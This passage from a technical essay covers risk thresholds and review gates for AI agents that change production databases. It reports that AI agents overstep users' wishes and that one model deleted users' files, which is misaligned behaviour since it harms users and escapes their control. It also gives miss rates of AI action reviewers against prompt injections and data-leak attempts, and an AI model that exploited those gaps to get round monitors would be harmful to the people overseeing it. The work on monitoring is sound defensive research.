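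Multiplying the odds by 0.32 is the same as subtracting 1.15 from the log-odds, so Platt scaling can make this correction exactly, with a = 1 and b = −1.15. Some versions of Platt scaling use the probability instead of its log-odds. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that these versions can't properly correct even a perfect model that was trained on data with a different share of failures. This matters for any critic trained on an equal mix of good and bad changes, a common way to deal with rare failures.

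The calculation assumes that the verdict and the critic's evidence are independent once we know whether a change is bad, which may well be false. Suppose the critic rated these 150 changes at 20% because they touch busy tables, and the verifier has no rule about traffic. The verifier might then accept 27 of the 30 bad changes instead of 9. The risk after acceptance would be 27/141, or 19%, but a company that relied on the formula would think it was 7%. The formula is also wrong if the critic has already seen the verdict, because the formula then counts the same evidence twice.

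So the formula is only a starting point, and the company should refit the critic on changes that the verifier has accepted. Only 3.4% of accepted changes are unsafe, so finding 20 unsafe ones means checking about 590. If the system also selects among candidates or sends work back for revision, the sample should consist of changes that have been through those stages too.

### When to refit

| Event | Why the old correction may fail |
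|---|---|
| New solver | It makes different mistakes, and makes them more or less often |
| New tool | The same script may now be safer or more dangerous, for example if a tool can undo a failed migration automatically |
| New verifier | A different share of the bad changes gets through |
| New type of task | The critic may understand it less well, or it may simply be harder |

Changing the verifier or the solver can have a large effect. If a new verifier accepted 10% of unsafe changes instead of 30%, a prior risk of 20% would fall to 2.6% instead of 7.3%. Park and colleagues found that the same scorer's uncorrected error on the same MATH500 questions ranged from 0.098 to 0.279, depending on the solver.

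A new version of the critic itself also needs a new fit. Among 30 retrained versions of Laya, the temperature adjustment for questions with three to five options ranged from 1.03 to 2.08, so reusing one version's adjustment for another could leave a substantial error.

After each of these events, the company can refit in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the changes that now reach the critic, and find out how they turned out, using copies of the database for any that the system blocks.
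2. If there are only a few failures, keep the old a and change only b, so that the average estimate matches the observed failure rate.
3. Once there are enough failures, fit both parameters, separately for each type of change where possible.
4. Test the new correction on changes that played no part in the fit.

An old correction is often better than none while the company collects new labels. When Khan and Misri put all the text in capital letters, Laya's average error rose to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text brought it down to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized text to 0.116. But in a stricter test, they fitted corrections on six sets of questions and applied them to a seventh, and this reduced the error for only 21 of 33 versions of the model. So until it has the new labels, the company should have the administrator review more of the changes whose estimates are just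 below the limit.

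## Deciding whether to act, check again or ask a person

For each change the verifier accepts, the company can run it, check it again, ask an administrator or refuse it. The cheapest choice depends on the critic's risk estimate, the size of the possible loss and the cost of another check.

### Comparing the risk with the cost of review

Let p be the probability that a change does harm, L the average loss when it does, and c the cost of a review. If a review catches every harmful change, running the change unreviewed costs pL on average and reviewing it costs c. The company should therefore run it without review when

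p < c/L.

If a failed change costs $2,000 and a review costs $50, a review is worth paying for when the risk of failure is above 2.5%. The critic rated 800 changes at 2%, so they run automatically. But 5% of them fail, and those 40 failures cost $80,000, twice the $40,000 it would have cost to review all 800. The critic's estimate was only three percentage points too low, but that was enough to put these changes below the threshold.

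The threshold is different for every size of loss. Here are the three changes from the earlier example, again with a review at $50:

| Change | Loss if it does harm | Threshold | Estimated risk | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an index on the orders table | $2,000 | 2.5% | 1% | Run it |
| Correct 5,000 customer addresses | $1,000 | 5% | 5% | Either |
| Drop the old orders table | $400,000 | 0.0125% | 0.5% | Review it |

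The company's 5% limit is therefore right only for losses of about $1,000. For table drops, the company would need about 24,000 drops without a loss to confirm that the risk is below 0.0125%, so it may as well require a review every time.

There are also checks that cost less than a person. Suppose that rehearsing a change on a copy of the database costs $10 and catches 70% of harmful changes, while the administrator costs $50 and catches 95%. Refusing a good change costs $500 in lost work. For a loss of $2,000, the expected costs are:

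| Choice | Expected cost | At a 5% risk | Cheapest when the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | 2,000p | $100 | below 0.7% |
| Rehearse it on a copy | 10 + 600p | $40 | 0.7% to 8% |
| Ask the administrator | 50 + 100p | $55 | 8% to 75% |
| Refuse it | 500(1 − p) | $475 | above 75% |

The rehearsal is the better choice for the 800 changes because, at a 5% risk, the administrator's extra accuracy isn't worth another $40 per change. These invented figures leave out the cost of repairing changes that a check stops and the cost of stopping good changes by mistake.

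A short program can apply these thresholds, and the critic's prompt doesn't need to include them. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system for accepting code patches that works this way. The reviewing model estimates the probability of failure from a prompt that doesn't mention costs, and ordinary code decides whether to accept each patch. A second model, used as an independent monitor, catches 54.5% of failing patches and passes 65% of good ones.

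When wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were weighted equally, the system accepted 58% to 68% of patches. When wrong acceptances were weighted ten times as heavily, every version of the system rejected everything. Vaughan considers rejecting everything correct in that case, and the odds rule for added checks supports that. A pass from this monitor multiplies the odds that a patch is bad by 0.455/0.65, or 0.7. With the ten-to-one weighting, the system should accept only patches with a risk below 1/11, or 9%. To meet that threshold after a pass, a patch would need a risk below 12.5% before the monitor's check, which is difficult for a solver to achieve on hard tasks.

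### Choosing a cut-off from past cases

The cost threshold works only if the critic's risk estimates are calibrated probabilities. A company that doesn't trust them to be can instead use them just to rank changes by risk, and set the cut-off using the known outcomes of past changes.

Suppose 500 past changes fall below some cut-off and 15 of them, or 3%, went wrong. The true rate may be higher, since the company could have been lucky. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula, gives the highest plausible rate, which here is about 4.6% with 95% confidence. The cut-off passes if the limit is 5%. With 3 failures in 100 changes, the observed rate is the same but the bound is 7.6%, so the cut-off fails. The 800 changes with a 2% estimate also fail, because 40 of them went wrong and the bound is about 6.5%.

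Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply this bound to models that judge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. They measure the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to the words "True" and "False". The procedure has three stages:

1. If the uncertainty is below a first cut-off, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise it searches the web, and the judge decides again with the top three results. If the new uncertainty is below a second cut-off, the system accepts the new verdict.
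3. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the case to a person.

They tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of 2,000 questions, using half of each set to choose the cut-offs and the other half to measure the errors. With an error limit of 20%, the search often made a large difference. The share of verdicts the system could accept from an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge rose from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. With a limit of 5%, however, the system accepted at most 21% of verdicts for any judge on any set, and usually almost none. The 5% result is more relevant here because the company wants limits of 5% or lower.

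Badshah and colleagues credit the gain to the retrieved evidence, but one of their own comparisons points to another cause as well. These are the shares of accepted verdicts for one judge, Qwen3-8B, on HotpotQA with the 20% limit:

| What the judge does when it is uncertain | Verdicts accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Asks itself whether its first verdict was correct | 7% |
| Uses the second prompt, but with no search results in it | 57% |
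| Uses the second prompt with search results | 74% |

Most of the increase came with the new prompt, before it contained any evidence. The evidence still added 17 points. The company should run the same kind of comparison before it pays for a new data source.

### What the guarantee covers

If the cut-off is fixed in advance, the bound supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among future accepted cases is at or below the limit. The 95% reflects chance variation in which past cases the company collected. The claim applies to the accepted cases as a group, not to any single change or type of change among them.

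Badshah and colleagues chose their cut-offs by searching up to a million pairs for the one that accepted the most verdicts. With so many candidates, some pair may pass by luck. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of pairs restores the guarantee but can greatly reduce the share of verdicts accepted. For the same judge with the 20% limit, that share fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on another hard set, but only from 100% to 93% on an easy set.

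They correctly note that neighboring cut-offs accept almost the same cases, and argue that this makes the correction far too strict. They also report that without it, the average error rate over 100 random splits never exceeded the limit. But the guarantee is about how many splits exceed the limit, which an average can't show.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn-Then-Test's rule of testing policies in a fixed order, from cautious to permissive. The company stops at the first policy that fails and deploys the last one that passed. Suppose the fifth policy is the first whose true risk is over the limit. The company can deploy an unsafe policy only if the fifth one passes its test, and if the test is valid, that happens at most 5% of the time. This is true however many policies come after the fifth, so the company doesn't need to divide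 the 5% among the policies.

All these methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. A new solver, judge or type of task breaks it, and the company needs new labels, as it does when it recalibrates a critic. But some changes do little damage. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches for two sets of questions three months later, most of the top results were different, but the error rate stayed below the limit with the old cut-offs.

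### Separate limits for recipients and credentials

An overall limit on how many changes go wrong can be met even when a small group of dangerous changes goes wrong often. If 10 of the company's 1,000 changes drop a table, all 10 could go wrong without exceeding an overall limit of 1%.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, make this point about the arguments that an agent passes to a tool. For example, a web page that the agent has read may reasonably influence the text of an email, but it shouldn't determine the recipient. They sort arguments into roles such as target, credential, command and content, and count a violation when untrusted text changes a value against the user's wishes. If a role makes up a share s of all arguments, an overall limit α allows a violation rate of up to α/s within that role. Targets, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up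 about 12% of arguments, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of targets. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, violations got through in only 2.9% of all arguments, but these included every target that had been attacked.

Their remedy gives each role its own limit, using conformal risk control. Each argument gets a score that is higher when the value looks more like the untrusted text than like the user's request. The system allows arguments that score below a cut-off. For each role, it chooses the highest cut-off at which

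(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past arguments in that role and k is the number of violations the cut-off would have let through. With 199 past recipients and one violation, the left side is 2/200, so a 1% limit holds.

This guarantee is weaker than the Clopper–Pearson one because it holds only on average over possible sets of past cases. For one violation in 199 cases, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 2.4%.

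Even with no violations, the formula can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Rahman and colleagues never had more than 22 credentials to calibrate on, so they pooled credentials with targets and commands, and the 1% guarantee applies only to the pool. The company therefore can't prove a separate limit for a rare action like dropping a table, even though having one would be sensible.

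Tests on recorded runs of six models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, show what this protection costs:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if flagged calls stop | Tasks completed if flagged values revert to trusted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One threshold for every argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Separate limits for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

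Stopping the last 2% of attacks more than halved the number of completed tasks when the system rejected flagged calls outright. The number fell much less when the system instead restored the value the user had asked for. The agents couldn't replan in these replays, so the drop might be smaller in real use.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the cut-offs to new models and attacks without refitting them. The separate limits for each role held in all eight cases, whether or not the conformal formula was used to choose the cut-offs, so most of the robustness came from treating the roles separately. But when they removed the attacker's exact wording, which the score mainly relied on, the score could barely distinguish good values from bad ones. Recalibration then kept violations under the limit only by interfering with 84% of harmless arguments. A guarantee therefore doesn't make a weak score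 useful, because a system may have to block nearly everything to keep it.

### Using a cheap check to decide when to pay for a strong one

A company that has just deployed an agent has no past cases to calibrate on. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) proposes a method that learns its thresholds during use. It combines a cheap check, which scores each answer from 0 to 1, with an expensive check that is assumed to be always right. The paper proves that if the cheap scores are calibrated probabilities, the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and runs the expensive check on those in between. The cost table at the start of this section has the same form, but with two kinds of check in the middle.

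Their algorithm doesn't need calibrated scores. It adjusts the upper threshold whenever the strong check finds a wrong answer:

- If the cheap score was above the threshold, so that the system would normally have accepted the answer, the threshold rises by 1 − α times a step size.
- If the score was below the threshold, the threshold falls by α times the same step.

With α = 5%, each rise in the upper threshold is 19 times as large as each fall. Rises and falls therefore balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold, a false-accept rate of 5%. The lower threshold works the same way for right answers that the system rejects.

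The system normally doesn't check the answers it accepts, so it would never discover a run of bad acceptances. To catch these, the algorithm sends a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept to the strong check. If it audits one in ten, each error it finds counts as ten. Because the audit comes before the decision, it also stops the errors it finds, unlike a monthly review of changes that have already run.

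The guarantee doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones, so it holds even if the solver gets worse or the tasks get harder. But it is very loose at first. With an audit rate of one in ten and a step size of 0.05, the formula allows the false-accept rate to exceed its target by about 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong answers. The company's 1,000 changes include only 100 unsafe ones. After 100 wrong answers, the allowance is over 100 points, so the guarantee doesn't limit the rate at all.

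The algorithm can still work well before the guarantee becomes useful. Kiyani and colleagues tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, checking each digit as the model proposed it:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Adaptive, error targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Adaptive, error targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

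The second policy used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. On the hardest math problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, using fewer strong checks reduced accuracy more, from 63.5% with 2.8 per problem to 60% with 2. The method also relies on the score alone, so its errors could all fall on one type of task.

### Two votes on the same stale data

The value of a second check depends heavily on where it gets its information. Suppose the owner withdraws approval for the orders migration, but the verifier reads an hour-old cached copy of the register that still lists the approval. A second verifier that reads the same cache will make the same mistake, whichever model it runs on.

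Zheng and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 2,880 simulated scenarios, built from 48 kinds of task such as restarting jobs, changing access rights and migrating schemas. Small models proposed the actions, and two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, served as verifiers. A verifier could read the data through a second interface to the solver's source, which might share its faults, or from an independent copy. Two verifiers had to approve each action. On the 849 unsafe proposals in the final test, both approved this often:

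| | Same data source | One vote from an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source cut false approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model cut them by about 11. The theory of correlated checks predicts that shared errors limit how much a second check helps, and in this case shared data caused more of those errors than a shared model did. Two models approved 81.7% of unsafe actions when both interfaces showed the same stale data, but 7.3% when one model read the independent copy. When every source was out of date, they still approved 41.4%.

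The sizes of these effects depend on the faults the researchers injected, many of which were stale data. The lowest figure also had a drawback, since Phi-4-mini wrongly rejected 63% of good proposals when it read the independent copy. With two models and two sources, the system safely completed only 27.5% of tasks, compared with 45.3% for one model and two sources.

The source effect also didn't appear on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, because an independent source doesn't help a verifier that can't interpret it. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer, and Qwen3-4B approved 17% of wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one.

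Better evidence didn't correct most unsafe proposals either. In a smaller test, solvers that had proposed an unsafe action saw the independent copy and could revise the proposal. Afterward, 69.8% of the proposals were still unsafe, so the system needs a check that can block unsafe actions.

### A 5% target and two unseen faults

Zheng and colleagues also built a controller that chooses among 37 combinations of checks. Its inputs are facts available during normal operation, such as the age of the data, the apparent health of each source and whether the target system can check some conditions itself. The controller balances the resources the checks use against the risk and the number of tasks completed, then uses the Learn-Then-Test order to set its level of caution.

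With a target of 5%, the controller executed an unsafe action in 1.9% of tasks (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 2.8%). It completed 38.2% of tasks safely without deferral (its coverage) and deferred 31.4% to a person. Executing everything would have been unsafe in 44.2% of tasks. A version of the controller had an unsafe-action rate of 12.7%, compared with 27.8% for two models voting on one source with the same budget, and it completed more tasks.

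The 1.9% is a share of all tasks, including those in which nothing ran. The system acted on roughly 40% of tasks, and close to 5% of those were unsafe. A company that wants a limit per executed action has to specify that, because a system can lower its risk per task by acting less often.

The controller missed its target under faults that were absent from the calibration data. Its unsafe execution rate reached 16% when partial updates were left out and 26% when ambiguous commits were. In the live tests, an ambiguous commit meant that the action had gone through but the reply was lost. Other unseen faults did less harm, and with one of them the controller deferred everything. It also deferred almost everything when the target was 1% or 2%, because eight kinds of task were too few to support such a low limit. The 5% result was measured but isn't guaranteed, because the bound behind it is approximate.

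The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the costs were in invented units (1 for a second look at the same source, 3 for an independent read and 10 for a person). The ranking of the mechanisms is therefore more credible than the percentages.

### Checking inside the write

Even perfect evidence can go out of date. The owner could withdraw approval in the second between the verifier reading the register and the migration starting. A database can prevent this if the check and the change are in the same transaction, a group of operations that it treats as a single step. Nothing can then alter the relevant records between the check and the change. Zheng and colleagues call such a check atomic.

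They tested it on a live service with a real database, in 216 episodes per policy. In 36 of these, they had another process change the data between the last check and the action.

| Check | Unsafe episodes | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Two models, shared cache | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one with an independent read | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Some conditions, inside the write | 13.0% | 81.0% |
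| Independent read, then some conditions inside the write | 2.8% | 41.2% |
| Controller, then some conditions inside the write | 4.2% | 68.5% |
| All conditions, inside the write | 0.0% | 81.0% |

The full check allowed no unsafe effects in 216 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4%. It also tied for the most completed tasks and took milliseconds, while two model votes took about six seconds. A correct check inside the write can't allow a violation of its own conditions, so the absence of unsafe effects mostly confirms that the code worked. The deliberate interference also shows that the gap exists but doesn't measure how often something would happen in it in practice.

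The partial check covered the state of the database but not the owner's approval, and every unsafe action it allowed during the interference involved a condition it didn't cover. The company should therefore store approvals, test results and maintenance windows where the migration's transaction can read them. A transaction can't look up whether traffic will surge in the next hour or whether a lawyer's letter covers the old table, so those questions still need a critic or a verifier model.

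If the database runs a change but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may try again and make the change twice. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues gave each request an identifier, so that a repeated request only returned the stored reply. None of the 96 retried requests took effect twice.

### Error rates of reviewers already in use

Two large developers have published error rates for models that approve the actions of coding agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, a quick first stage flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage reasons about them. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to the 17% given earlier. That tradeoff is reasonable for routine coding. For a production database, the company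 running it could send everything the first stage flags to an administrator.

OpenAI's Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can affect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

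The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had also approved. If it denies the other 0.9% by mistake, that would produce six or seven denials in 720 requests, so nearly all the denials in the snapshot could be false alarms. But some could be dangerous requests that a user would have approved without reading.

| Test | Reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | Claude Code | 17% |
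| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| Synthetic actions that overstepped the user's wishes | Codex | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | Codex | 0.7% |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hid in something the agent reads. Readers can't use the table to rank the two products, because each developer wrote its own tests. The 0.7% covers only some kinds of attack. With deletions and data tampering included, Codex's reviewer missed 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of those cases weren't serious.

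Harder cases produce much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous server administration requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these actions never reached the reviewing model, because Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside its project without review. Such edits are normally harmless because the user can undo them, but editing a migration script is dangerous if another program later runs the script automatically. The company needs to place its check where the script reaches the database.

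In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded in 19% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.8% with Codex's reviewer on. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any reviewer, so nearly all of that protection came from the models themselves, and the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better than Codex's.

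Both developers warn against relying on these reviewers too much. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which their reviewer could be misled, and note that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it. Still, switching such protections off has had bad results. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that reported deletions of users' files by GPT-5.6 were most common when people ran Codex with full access and without the sandbox or the reviewer.

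### When the person is the weak check

Zheng and colleagues assumed that every case sent to a person ends safely, and the first threshold in this section is based on the same assumption. To test how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

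The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is reviewer fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit after seeing dozens of harmless ones.

Adding these testers to the automatic reviewer would have helped very little. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers had stopped only six of them. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16.

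The testers weren't working on their own code, nothing they cared about was at stake, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. An administrator who would have to restore the orders table themselves would probably be more careful. But real use also suggests that people approve requests out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of whole plans, though most individual requests are presumably harmless.

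People also switch the checks off when they are constantly asked for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all approvals, and OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", even though such commands can do almost anything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with these results if people review a single migration more carefully than they review each request in a long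 series of approvals.

An imperfect reviewer changes the cost threshold. If the reviewer catches a share d of harmful changes, a review saves dpL on average, so it is worth its cost only when

p > c/(dL).

For the 800 changes with a true risk of 5%, a loss of $2,000 and a review at $50, the totals are:

| Share of harmful changes the reviewer catches | Threshold for review | Cost of reviewing all 800 |
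|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | $40,000 |
| 80% | 3.1% | $56,000 |
| 50% | 5% | $80,000 |
| 13.6% | 18.4% | $109,120 |

Running all 800 without review costs $80,000. A reviewer who catches fewer than half of the harmful changes therefore costs the company more than no review would, and one who performs like Anthropic's testers raises the total cost by almost $30,000.

The share d also depends on how many changes the company sends for review. Of its 1,000 changes, 200 have risk estimates of 20% or 60%, and 60 of those go wrong. Suppose the administrator reviews only those 200 and catches 80% of the bad ones, which is 48. If the company also sends the other 800, the administrator sees all 100 bad changes but might catch only 40% of them. The administrator would then review five times as many changes and stop 40 bad ones instead of 48.

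The company can measure d directly by slipping a few changes known to be unsafe into the administrator's queue, with a safeguard that stops them from running. It should compare d for short and long queues, and for different kinds of change. If d falls as the queue grows, the company can raise the threshold for review or use rehearsals for the middle range of risks. It can also ask for one decision on a whole migration plan instead of 30 decisions on its steps. If the administrator doesn't answer, the change should wait, unless waiting is itself dangerous, as when a disk is about to fill up.
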